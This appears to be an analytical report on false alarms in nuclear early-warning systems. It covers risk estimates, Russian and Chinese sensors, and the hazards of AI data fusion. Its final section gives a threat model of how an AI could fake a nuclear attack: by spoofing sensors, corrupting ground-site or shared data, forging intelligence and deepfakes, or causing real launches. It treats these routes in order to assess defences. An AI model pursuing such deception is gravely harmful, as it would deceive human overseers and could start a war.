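Marsh gave the most reassuring estimate. She took the six threat assessment conferences that NORAD recorded from 1978 to 1980 and treated them as false alarms on one type of sensor, occurring at random about once a year. A president who launched on a single-sensor warning might therefore face an accidental war after as little as a year. A president who waited for dual phenomenology would launch by mistake only if false alarms on the two types of sensor overlapped for at least three minutes, the time she allowed for carrying out the launch order.

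For a 30-minute missile flight, that means the second false alarm has to begin within 27 minutes of the first. With 525,600 minutes in a year, the chance is about one in 19,467, and at one alarm a year the expected wait is 19,467 years. For a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, the window is nine minutes and the wait is about 58,400 years. Marsh considered both figures minimums because she had also counted overlaps between sensors of the same family.

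These figures are minimums only if the false alarms are independent, as Marsh explicitly assumed. If 1 per cent of the yearly alarms came from a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, the expected wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 100. Her estimate is useful for showing how rare coincidences would be, but it leaves out shared causes, which are probably the larger risk.

In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) modelled the sensors, communications links and computers as a single system. They compared four response policies, including launch on impact, launch on attack assessment and launch under attack, and treated the choice between them as depending partly on how reliable the system's information was. This framework is better for studying shared faults than a model of sensors alone, because reports from different sensors come together in the links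 and computers.

A year later, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) published a much more alarming figure in *Accidental Nuclear War*, using a mathematical model of the steps from an alarm to a launch. They concluded that in a major crisis there would be almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from an attack unless the superpowers adopted launch on warning. If they did, NORAD's figures implied about a 50 per cent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

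The main difference from Marsh's estimate is that Wallace and colleagues assumed that a crisis was under way and that leaders would not wait for a second kind of sensor. Their 50 per cent is therefore a risk per crisis, not per year. If such a crisis happens once in 50 years, the annual figure is about 1 per cent, before considering whether leaders would really launch.

Barrett and colleagues tried to include all these steps. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to a launch on a false warning, and treated false alarms as arriving randomly at a steady average rate. Because most of the inputs were uncertain, they used Monte Carlo simulation, giving each input a range and running the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

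Their mean estimate of the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false warning was 2 per cent. The median was 0.9 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of results ranged from 0.02 per cent to 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false warning in calm times, the mean fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. The time leaders had to decide was among the most important inputs. When they assumed that both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median in the main case fell from 0.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

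The most questionable input is how likely a leader would be to launch on a false warning. No leader has ever done so, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler knew of only one case, Russia's 1995 alarm, in which a leader explicitly considered it. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) uses a distribution based on that one case for calm times, with an average of one in three. For a crisis, it treats every probability from zero to one as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. These are reasonable ways to express ignorance, but they put the average far from zero. Someone who thought that a president would launch on a false warning only one time in 100 would get a much smaller risk.

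The time needed to resolve an alarm matters almost as much. Barrett and colleagues took about 3.5 minutes as the most likely average and assumed that a fixed share of the remaining alarms ends each minute. In 1983 NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats, or about 21 every 30 days. The chance that at least one of 21 alarms would outlast the deadline falls from 98 per cent with six minutes to decide to about half with 12 minutes and 7 per cent with 20.

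The six threat assessment conferences are harder still to interpret. Marsh counted them as errors by one type of sensor. Barrett and colleagues used the same six but assumed that such a conference normally meant a second sensor had corroborated the first. Neither description fits the mixture of causes behind the known cases. An estimate of dual phenomenology depends most on how often both kinds of sensor give a false report together, which the counts do not measure.

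The data are also old, because NORAD stopped releasing its counts in the mid-1980s. Three decades later, Barrett and colleagues had to apply American figures from 1977 to 1983 to both countries. They advised readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends. They checked their results against the absence of an accidental war in the 37 years after 1975, but that check could rule out only an average annual risk above about 8 per cent.

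Some writers have declined to give an estimate. Phillips and Starr, in *Eliminate Launch on Warning*, say that the probability of a threat conference reaching the wrong conclusion "cannot be determined". They use a risk of 1 per cent a year only to show how a small danger accumulates, reaching 26 per cent over 30 years. Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, mapped the ways a nuclear war could start but gave no probability, because they thought that would take more detailed analysis than one paper could provide.

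The published figures are less useful for spoofed warnings than their range suggests. Marsh left sabotage out of her calculation and acknowledged that including it would shorten the expected wait. Barrett and colleagues included terrorist nuclear attacks that might look like an attack by the other superpower, but assumed that their timing was random. They conceded that terrorists might wait for a crisis or help to cause one. An estimate for a capable deceiver would need a value for d that changed with the political situation, and such a value cannot be derived from past accident rates.

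## Warning systems without a separate second check: Russia, China and automated data fusion

Someone who wanted to start a nuclear war with a faked warning could deceive whichever country's leaders had the least chance to check it before acting. If that country was Russia or China, careful American procedures would not help, because a Russian or Chinese launch at American targets would bring American retaliation and lead to much the same war as deceiving the United States would.

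Russia and China both have infrared satellites and large radars, the equipment needed for dual phenomenology. This gives them a useful second check only if the second sensor can report in time and someone has to wait for its report. Newer software can also weaken the check, in the United States as well, by merging the two kinds of evidence before anyone compares them.

### Russia's satellites and radars in 2026

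Russia's current warning satellites, called Tundra, are part of the EKS system. Russia announced the system in 1999, and Hendrickx dates the main contract to March 2002 in *EKS*. The first satellite did not fly until November 2015. Russia has launched six, the last in November 2022, into long elliptical orbits that keep them high above the northern hemisphere for hours at a time. The full system is supposed to have ten satellites, some of them in geosynchronous orbit.

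It is unclear how many of the six satellites still work. Pavel Podvig, the Moscow-trained physicist who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, counted three in March 2025 in *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025). By December, in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025), he thought perhaps only one was left, because the others had stopped making the regular manoeuvres that correct their orbits. He partly withdrew this within days in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), after colleagues pointed out that four satellites still reached their highest points over roughly the same places. All four had begun to drift west at about the same time, which looked like a planned move, and they were still transmitting normally. He conceded that he might have "jumped the gun", though he still thought the orbits did not look healthy.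 He expected the matter to become clear within months, but the site's *Blog archive* lists no later post on the satellites up to August 2026.

Podvig's status page, *Early warning*, suggests that four satellites could watch every likely launch area continuously, but that reliable detection would probably take all ten. The satellites' data go to one control centre near Moscow and another in the Far East, and then to a single command centre at Solnechnogorsk. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) describes a fire at the control centre near Moscow in May 2001 that cut contact with all four working warning satellites. Three never returned to service, and Russia had no warning from space for almost four months.

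The radars are in better shape. The status page lists 15 as working, at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus. Many are modern Voronezh radars, built after Podvig predicted in 2003 that Russia would never have a complete radar network. His August 2026 update, *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026), casts doubt on some of them. Ukrainian drones appear to have damaged both radars at Armavir, in the south, in May 2024, and he does not know whether they have resumed operation. He is also unsure whether the old radar at Olenegorsk still works and whether its replacement is finished. Olenegorsk is on the Kola Peninsula, next to the waters off Norway from which American submarines could fire.

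Podvig has said repeatedly that gaps in the satellite fleet are no cause for alarm, because Russia relies on satellites less than the United States does. He may be right about the risk of an accidental launch, but officers used to working without satellites may not give much weight to a satellite that detects nothing while the radars show an attack.

### Can the satellites look straight down?

The older Soviet and Russian satellites, called Oko, viewed the American missile fields from the side, including during the false alarm of 1983, so a missile's plume would appear against black space. A satellite that looks straight down has to find the plume against sunlit clouds and ground. It needs many detectors, each covering an area small enough for the plume to stand out. Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, puts the number at 2,000 to 6,000 detectors in a line.

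Postol believes that Russia has still not mastered this. He described the consequences to the journalist David Shipler, who asked both men about it in 2022. Satellites that look sideways cover only a tiny part of North America. They detect a missile late, when it is high and its plume is dimmer, and glowing layers of the atmosphere can mislead them. They also cannot watch the oceans, so Russia would have no satellite warning of an attack from submarines.

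Postol's evidence is circumstantial. All the Tundra satellites went into the same kind of elliptical orbit as the older Oko satellites, and he infers that they also look at the Earth's edge. But the United States puts downward-looking sensors in elliptical orbits too, to cover the far north, so the orbit does not show which way the Tundras look. Postol also argued that Russia had nine satellites, when two or three would be enough if they could look down. That count seems to describe the Oko system, which needed nine for round-the-clock coverage. Podvig's records show that the last Oko satellites had stopped working by 2015 and that Russia has launched only six Tundras.

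Podvig told Shipler that he was "fairly confident" that the Tundra satellites could look down, but offered little hard information. According to his 2026 post, the Oko satellites had to hold their positions precisely to keep the right view of the Earth's edge, but the Tundras apparently do not. If the Tundras are working normally while they drift, that is evidence that they look down. But Podvig also uses their presumed ability to look down to explain why drifting satellites might still be working, so each conclusion depends on the other.

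Podvig's view seems more likely, but neither man has shown what the sensors can do. Even a working look-down sensor would not prove that the system has few false alarms.

### The minutes Russian leaders would have

Podvig and Postol agree that Russian leaders would have very little time. Postol lists the steps that would take up that time. Once a missile has risen above the horizon, the radars need about a minute to track it, and a conference takes one to three. Sending and authenticating the order takes two to four minutes, the missile crews need another one to three, and a launched missile takes a minute to get clear of its silo. The total is six to 12 minutes, which the table subtracts from the radar warning time in each scenario.

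| Apparent attack | Radar warning before impact | Time left for further checks and thought |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs from Wyoming (Shipler) | About 17 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| Submarine missiles from near Norway (Shipler) | Just over 10 minutes | None to 4 minutes |
| Submarine missiles (Postol) | 7–8 minutes | None to 2 minutes |

Podvig himself attributes Russia's lack of a second check to geography, writing that the radar warning "comes too late to provide a useful check" on the satellites. By Shipler's figures, this seems too strong for ICBMs, since leaders could wait for the radars and still have at least five minutes after a conference. Podvig would be right if the radars detected the missiles later than Shipler assumes. The gap of "tens of minutes" that Forden and colleagues gave would leave ten minutes of radar warning or less.

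Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian arms control researcher who served in the Soviet air force, gives a very different figure in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019). He writes that satellites detect a launch only about a minute before the radars do. That cannot be right for missiles launched from Wyoming, which stay below the Russian radars' horizon for much longer. It could be about right for missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast. In that case both sensors might report almost together, but leaders would have hardly any time to use the result.

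If a warning is faked, the dispute over the satellites matters mainly when the supposed attack comes from submarines. If Postol is right, radar is the only early sensor for such an attack, and nothing would contradict a false radar picture until the warheads failed to arrive. If Podvig is right, satellites that detected no launch could expose the false picture within a minute or two, if enough of them were working and officers trusted them. Radars could not check a false satellite report of an ICBM attack until the missiles should have come into view.

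### When Russia might launch

Russia's public policy allows a launch based on warning data. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the five conditions for possible nuclear use in Russia's 2024 executive order. One is the receipt of "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. The published condition does not define "reliable" or mention a second sensor.

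Another condition is reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off and are crossing the Russian border. This extends the policy to warnings that are harder to check with a second sensor.

A third condition covers actions against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, which could include attacks on warning radars. Ukraine's strike on the radar at Armavir did not lead to nuclear use, so Russia does not seem to treat every attack on a radar as a reason to launch. But in a crisis, an unexplained failure in the warning system could add to Russian leaders' fears when it should make them doubt the data.

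The conditions describe when Russia could use nuclear weapons but do not commit it to using them. According to Kristensen and colleagues, an order from President Putin also needs the agreement of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. This guards against a rash or unauthorised order, but only weakly against a false warning, because Putin and the second official would probably be relying on the same warning data.

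Observers also disagree about how likely Russia is to use the option. Podvig argued in 2003 that the Soviet Union had never made launch on warning its main plan. Its warning system was meant to detect a massive attack and had obvious gaps, including the submarine patrol areas. Soviet planners expected a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days before any nuclear use, when they could raise the alert level and make their forces harder to destroy. In 2016 he argued that commanders would still wait for signs of an actual attack, such as nuclear explosions. Shipler thinks the official policy has since moved away from that approach, because its 2020 version already listed data on a missile launch as a condition for using nuclear weapons.

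Postol thinks the short warning times force Moscow to give launch authority to lower commanders in advance, or to arrange for an automatic launch under some conditions. Ryabikhin's account gives this little support for ordinary circumstances, since he describes a launch as requiring codes from at least two of the three terminals held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Russia's Perimeter system is meant for when those leaders can no longer give orders.

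If Podvig is right about the habits of Russian commanders, their willingness to wait may protect against a faked warning better than a second sensor would. But outsiders have inferred this habit mostly from the design of Soviet forces, and it is hard to know how well it would hold up in a crisis today.

### Automatic warnings

Ryabikhin also describes how much of the Russian warning process is automatic. The designers of Oko planned a visual channel through which an operator would help evaluate what the satellites detected, but later dropped it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion. The system now raises the threat level by itself. The operator reports through a separate channel that the system has issued a warning, and can argue that the information should go no further.

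This reverses the usual order of a human check. The warning already exists, and the operator has only minutes to argue against it, instead of having to approve it first. Ryabikhin adds that the whole process would be impossible without people, so the operator's objection presumably has some influence, but how much it has in practice is not public.

He also acknowledges a gap in the designers' argument. They base the algorithms on models of what an enemy might do, but he writes that nobody can foresee every natural event, operator's mistake or "provocative" action and include it in the algorithms. He considers Russia's nuclear command system safe from cyberattack because it is isolated from the internet, but calls the warning system "quite open to cyber-attack". This is one researcher's judgement from 2019, and he gives little technical support for it. If he is right, a cyberattack could more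 easily deceive Russia's commanders than take over their weapons.

### China's early warning counterstrike

For decades China kept a small nuclear force and planned to retaliate after an attack. It is now building the means to launch before incoming warheads explode, a capability the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike". According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (December 2025), China probably made progress towards this in 2024 and will go on refining and practising it for the rest of the decade.

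China launched two more warning satellites, known as Huoyan-1, in 2024 and early 2025. They are in geosynchronous orbit and probably carry infrared sensors. They can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China also has several large phased-array radars, which detect missiles from thousands of kilometres away and "probably can corroborate" the satellite alerts.

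China has missiles that it could launch on warning of an attack. In December 2024 it fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to do in an early warning counterstrike. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which very likely have this role. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists has not been able to confirm the number from commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may have other sources.

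Korda concludes from the Pentagon's account that China seems to be developing a system like those of the United States and Russia. He describes both of those systems as relying on dual phenomenology, which is hard to reconcile with Podvig's and Postol's descriptions of Russia. His conclusion about China is reasonable as a claim about what the equipment can do, but a radar that can corroborate a satellite's alert is a safeguard only if someone waits for that corroboration before acting.

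Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, looked for signs of such a rule in Chinese military writing and judged that China "likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards". Much of their evidence concerns speed. A 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert, but hardly mentions false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that Chinese authors worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, a Chinese institution praised an official at a missile-force research academy for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

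The Chinese specialists who do discuss false alarms mostly propose technical remedies. Some study what misleads infrared satellites, or how to combine several radar scans before accepting a target. Others, including some linked to the military, want to merge data from many sensors and rely on machine learning to interpret it. Richter and Tom think China may prefer this to a rule requiring commanders to wait for two separate reports.

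Other evidence points away from automatic retaliation in China. In 2021 an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against it. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should stay in control of nuclear decisions. Richter and Tom consider an automated Chinese retaliation system unlikely.

They acknowledge that a confident judgement is difficult, and they conclude, more mildly than in their summary, that China does not seem to be pursuing strong dual phenomenology requirements "as a strategic priority". They would change their minds if they found that merged data had only an advisory role, that separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more often, but they found few such signs.

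This is fairly weak evidence about the actual procedure. Engineers in any country write papers about better detection, while the rules for assessing an attack are secret. The American rules are known only in part, and largely because the government released old documents. If China had a strict rule, it would probably not appear in a technical journal.

Lack of time would not explain the absence of such a rule, at least for ICBMs. An alert four minutes into a 30-minute flight leaves 26 minutes before impact. If China's radars detected American missiles about 17 minutes before impact, as Shipler's figures suggest for Russia's, commanders could compare the radar report with the first alert and still have time to act. An attack from submarines in the western Pacific would leave much less time.

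### How data fusion works

Data fusion means combining measurements from several sensors into one verdict, usually with software. For example, when a satellite and a radar detect the same missile, the satellite measures the missile's direction and brightness every few seconds while the engines burn, and the radar later measures its distance, direction and speed.

The software first converts both sets of measurements to the same coordinates and the same clock. Timing matters because a missile travelling at seven kilometres a second moves 700 metres in a tenth of a second. The software then matches measurements that belong to the same object, which is easy with one missile but hard with hundreds. The missile's engines have usually burned out by the time the radar detects it, so the software projects the satellite's track forward and checks whether the radar's track continues it.

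It then combines the matching measurements into one track, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Finally, a model compares the track, the brightness and other features with those of known missiles and produces a score, such as "98 per cent likely to be an attack".

Data fusion has real advantages. If two sensors each locate an object to within about ten kilometres, and their errors are independent, averaging the two positions reduces the error to about seven kilometres. Fusion is also faster than having people compare reports, and two signals too weak to trigger an alarm separately may be convincing together. Richter and Tom point out that a merged system can keep working when one sensor fails.

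The main disadvantage is that a single score can hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose that, during a crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 1,000. The satellites report a mass launch, a signal that the model treats as a million times as likely in a real attack as without one. The radars are working and have had time to detect the missiles, but report nothing, which is a twentieth as likely in a real attack as without one. Together, these figures give odds of about 50 to one, so the screen shows a 98 per cent chance of an attack. It would show the same figure if two much weaker reports agreed, each about 224 times as likely in an attack as without one.

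An officer who sees only the score cannot tell these cases apart. In the first case, the radars detected nothing, and the score stays high only because the model gives so much weight to the infrared signal. If an unfamiliar reflection caused that signal, the factor of a million is badly wrong, and the empty radar screen was the best clue to the error. A rule that required satellites and radars to detect an attack separately would leave this warning unconfirmed.

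| Situation | One merged verdict | Two separate verdicts that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in one sensor | The other sensor helps to correct it | Each verdict has to cope with its own noise |
| Radar fails | The score continues, based on satellites alone | Confirmation stops, and officers know why |
| Satellites report an attack, working radars detect nothing | The score may still be high | The disagreement is visible |
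| Error in one model | The whole verdict may be wrong | The other verdict can expose it |
| Speed | Available as soon as the score is high enough | Has to wait for the slower sensor |

The second row shows how a feature that helps detection can undermine confirmation. A system that keeps working well after losing its radars may go on producing high-confidence scores while officers still believe those scores are based on radar evidence.

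The merged model is also a shared cause of error. In the worked example, each type of sensor gave a false report on one day in 1,000, and two independent sensors did so together on one day in a million. A merged model that gave a false verdict on one day in 10,000 would be ten times as reliable as either sensor, but it would still be wrong 100 times as often as the independent pair.

Its designers could demand stronger evidence and aim for an error on only one day in a million. But they could not confirm that rate by experience, since a million days is about 2,700 years. An error rate of one day in 1,000 shows up within several years. Two separate verdicts can therefore have a very low joint error rate even though each can be tested, as long as they are independent.

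Software that merges sensor data could still show each sensor's separate report beside the combined track. Richter and Tom say explicitly that fusion does not prove that a country lacks dual phenomenology. They worry that operators with only minutes to decide may rely on a merged result that looks certain and ignore the separate reports.

### American plans for machine learning

The United States is moving in the same direction as China, at least in its research. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the Space Force reduce false missile tracks. The software judges whether an object is a missile from features such as its speed, shape and altitude. This could make one sensor's reports more reliable without merging them with another sensor's, but any filter that removes false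 tracks may also remove a real one.

A more ambitious project came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which invited proposals until 24 September 2026, asks for AI software that combines satellite images, radar data, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It has to send alerts with confidence scores both to people and directly to other machines. It should be able to run with an analyst taking part in each decision, with a person only supervising, or fully automatically.

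The project's solicitation covers space and missile threats in general and is not a plan to automate nuclear attack assessment. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) connects it with missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. A fast merged verdict may make sense there, because firing at a nonexistent missile wastes an expensive interceptor, a much smaller mistake than starting a war. But data and tools can move from one use to another, as in the Air Force's project to bring missile-defence data into the ITW/AA system.

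DIU's requirements also include "transparent reasoning" and "data provenance", a record of where each piece of data came from. This addresses the hidden-disagreement problem if the finished software shows the record clearly enough for someone to use it in a few minutes. It does not address an error in the shared model, because an officer could have a perfect record of which sensors contributed and still not know that the model had misjudged them.

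Including intelligence reports can also lead to a crisis being counted twice. If the reports describe a crisis, the model will probably raise its score to allow for it, and an officer who knows about the crisis may then allow for it again. In the earlier example, one sensor's report in a crisis justified a 49 per cent belief in an attack. Counting the crisis twice would raise this to 99.9 per cent with no new evidence.

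Agahi sees a better case for AI that looks for faults in the warning system. Software could search sensor readings for unusual patterns and alert officers when an alarm probably comes from broken equipment. This would give officers an added reason to doubt a warning while keeping the sensors' reports separate. She cautions that software may be good at detecting launches but poor at judging whether one is a real threat, because that depends on political and military circumstances it may not interpret correctly.

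### A separate algorithm for each sensor

Richter and Tom's "dual algorithms" would keep machine learning but restore the separation between infrared and radar. One model would process only infrared data and another only radar data, and each would produce its own assessment and track. A simple comparison, which officers could check, would then show whether the two tracks fitted the path of a single missile. A merged track could still help predict where a missile would land, but it would not count as confirmation.

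Two programs are less independent if one company built both, trained them on the same simulated attacks and updated them through the same system, because one mistake could then affect both. Simulation is hard to avoid because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack, and DIU counts the ability to use synthetic data in a bidder's favour. Using separate teams, simulations and computers would reduce the overlap but would be expensive. Even then, both teams might share a wrong idea of what an attack looks like.

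Separate algorithms are also less sensitive and slower than a merged system, which is a serious drawback for a country that fears losing its missiles in their silos. In an ICBM attack on the United States, waiting for the radars still leaves time for a decision. In a submarine missile attack on Russia, the launch steps alone may take up all the warning time. Separate algorithms could show Russian officers that the sensors disagreed, but would not give them more time to find out why.

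## What an AI would have to falsify, and what independent sensors would stop

An AI trying to fake an attack could target the sensors, the computers that handle their reports, or the people who interpret them. The table divides the methods into five broad classes. A second type of sensor protects well against only two: physically deceiving a sensor, and corrupting the data at one sensor's ground site.

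| Class | What the AI would need | Would a second type of sensor expose it? | What else might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a sensor physically | Equipment that produces convincing heat or radio signals | Very probably | Views from other angles; implausible tracks |
| Corrupting data at one ground site | Access to that site's computers or lines | Yes, if it covers the area and reports in time | Other sites of the same type |
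| Corrupting a shared component | Access to a computer or link that handles both kinds of data | No | Data taken directly from the sensors; calls to their crews |
| Forging intelligence, messages or video | Convincing content and a way to get it to officials | Only if the forgery is about missiles already in flight | Tracing the claim to its origin; contact with the other government |
| Causing a real launch or explosion | Influence over real weapons or rockets, or over the people in charge of them | No, because both types report correctly | Predicted impact point; launch notices; contact with the other government |

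### Deceiving a sensor physically

To deceive a sensor physically, an AI would have to produce heat or radio waves that the sensor would register as a missile. It could not do this with software alone, because it would need equipment in suitable places and people or machines to operate it. Someone might notice these preparations.

Dual phenomenology protects best against faked infrared signals and radar echoes. After a false infrared signal, the radars would detect no warheads a few minutes later, and the satellites would have detected no launch before false radar echoes. To fake both, the AI would have to imitate two parts of the same flight as seen from different places, and do so for hundreds of missiles if the attack was to look like a serious first strike.

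Machine learning could make physical deception somewhat easier. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three RAND workshops of specialists in AI and nuclear security. It describes "input manipulation", in which an attacker slightly alters what a trained model receives. Changes too small for a person to see have made image-recognition software choose whatever category the attacker wanted, and the attacker did not need access to the trained model.

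Geist and Lohn thought this might be harder in nuclear matters, where an attacker may not know all the inputs. Their example was the opposite of a faked warning: a model judges real incoming missiles to be safe. But a model that can wrongly dismiss an attack may also wrongly report one, which is another reason to keep separate models for infrared and radar data.

### Corrupting data at one ground site

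In November 1979 and June 1980, officers recognised the warnings as false because data directly from the sensors contradicted the displays. That check would fail if an AI had altered the data at a sensor's ground site before the site sent them out. Every command post would receive the same false data over its direct lines, and the site's own crew would confirm them in good faith.

A second type of sensor is most valuable in this case because it has its own sites and crews. How quickly it would expose the deception depends on which data are false. If a radar seems to be tracking missiles that no satellite detected, officers can see the contradiction at once. If the satellite data are false, officers have to wait for the radars. That would leave some time to decide in an apparent ICBM attack but almost none in an apparent submarine attack.

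An AI might try to corrupt infrared and radar data at separate sites. This would be harder than corrupting data at one site, but probably by less than the arithmetic for accidents suggests. Suppose the AI had a one-in-ten chance of corrupting any given site's data unnoticed. If success at one site were independent of success at the other, its chance of corrupting both unnoticed would be one in 100. But success at each depends on how the AI's skill compares with the military's defences. If the sites use similar software and procedures, an AI that could get past one site's defences could probably get past the other's, so its chance of corrupting both might be close to one in ten.

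The false reports would also have to match one another. A mass attack should appear on several radars, each with its own view of the missiles, and the radar tracks should continue the satellite tracks. A capable planner could produce this match more easily than random errors could, but someone might notice the intrusion at each additional site.

### Corrupting a shared component

If an AI could alter the infrared and radar data after they are combined, a single intrusion could make both types of sensor appear to report an attack. Having the second type would then do harm, because officers would trust the false warning more when both seemed to confirm it.

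Data that bypass the shared component would be a much better check, as they were in 1979 and 1980. But a deceiver would have reason to interfere with the direct lines too, or to keep officers too busy to look at the data on them.

Telephone calls to the sensor crews should also help, but they are weaker evidence than they were in 1980 because software can now imitate voices. Officers can reduce this problem by placing the call themselves on a known military line, since an incoming call is easier to fake.

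### How well AI can attack and defend software

Corrupting data means breaking into well-guarded computers or getting help from someone who already has access. There is now a good deal of evidence about AI's ability to break into computers. A cyberattack usually takes two skills: finding a flaw in software and exploiting it to make the software do something its owner does not want.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April so they could secure their software. It combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of them about exploiting flaws, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

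The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Spending may explain part of this apparent large jump in ability, since Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Epoch AI also describes a hard case, curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four others that turned out not to be real.

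Models can also link these skills together. In controlled tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would have taken human professionals days. Epoch AI notes that it got all the way through one of the institute's simulated networks, which no other model had done, in three of ten attempts.

AI has continued to improve since these tests, so they are a lower limit for what the best models can do in December 2026. But they provide little direct evidence about warning systems, because the institute told the model to attack and gave it network access, and the target networks were built to be vulnerable.

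AI can also help defenders. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking the proof. It used to be too slow for most software. Verifying one small operating-system kernel took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found some bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the proofs cover compiled code, the form in which a program runs.

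This could be particularly useful if people distrust the AI that writes the proofs, because an ordinary program can check each step. People still have to make sure that the AI has proved the right property. For instance, some of Anthropic's proofs show that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Such a proof rules out one common way of taking over a program, but security also depends on many other properties.

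Even perfect software would pass on a false message in the correct form, and so would the redundancy check that engineers added after June 1980. Proofs that the software is correct could make it much harder to corrupt a ground site or a shared computer, but they would not protect against a physically deceived sensor, a forged video or a real rocket.

### Why a warning network may be a harder target

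A nuclear warning system would probably resist attack better than the networks in these tests, mainly because of its isolation. No AI, however skilled, can attack a computer it has no way to reach, and the military has kept parts of its command system off the public internet. Dedicated communications lines also limit access, since a line with one purpose has fewer points of entry.

However, warning networks are rarely completely isolated. They have to collect data from distant places, and their new software, spare parts and maintenance come from outside. DeGering's warning about NORAD's networks and Ryabikhin's about Russia's warning system also suggest that isolation is incomplete, though both give little technical detail.

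Old equipment offers a different kind of protection, because AI models have probably seen very little public writing about a one-off military system from the 1980s. They have probably seen a great deal about common software, such as the Linux kernel and the part of a web browser that runs programs in web pages, and the tests that Epoch AI used concentrate on such software. But secrecy stops protecting a system once its details leak, and old software may contain flaws that nobody has looked for. The protection will also shrink as the military replaces its old equipment, which it has already begun to do with its satellites.

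The crews are harder to assess. They watch real launches every day and should be good at noticing an odd one. But nobody has ever seen a real mass attack, so their idea of one comes from exercises and simulations. A fabricated attack would presumably look much like those, as the simulation data did in November 1979.

*Risky Business*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, predicts that AI will both help and harm the cybersecurity of nuclear weapons and their command systems. Public information makes it hard to be more definite. Isolation and unfamiliar equipment probably make a warning network much harder to break into than the test results suggest, but nobody outside the military can tell how much harder, or how long that will last.

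### Forging intelligence, messages and video

An AI may not need access to the warning system to deceive people. It could try to convince officials directly that an attack is coming, using forged documents, messages, images or recordings.

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher 2025, in *Foreign Affairs*) is the fullest recent argument that faked evidence of an attack is dangerous. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that if American sensors detected a threat, officials would look for other evidence, which might include satellite data on known military bases, recent statements by foreign leaders, foreign news and social media. This is sensible, but deepfakes (convincing fake videos, images or recordings) are easiest to plant in news and social media.

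A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons. In 2023, another made some people believe that President Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation. Dumbacher adds that President Trump and many of his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes on social media. This shows that deepfakes reach them without passing through an intelligence agency, though not that deepfakes would mislead them about a nuclear attack.

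A second type of sensor can expose a faked report of missiles in flight, because neither satellites nor radars will have detected any. It doesn't help against faked evidence that an attack is being prepared, because missile-warning sensors have nothing to detect until missiles are launched. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduces three scenarios by the security researcher Herbert Lin, none of which depends on a false sensor report. In them, AI shapes leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals that nuclear-armed countries use to show their intentions.

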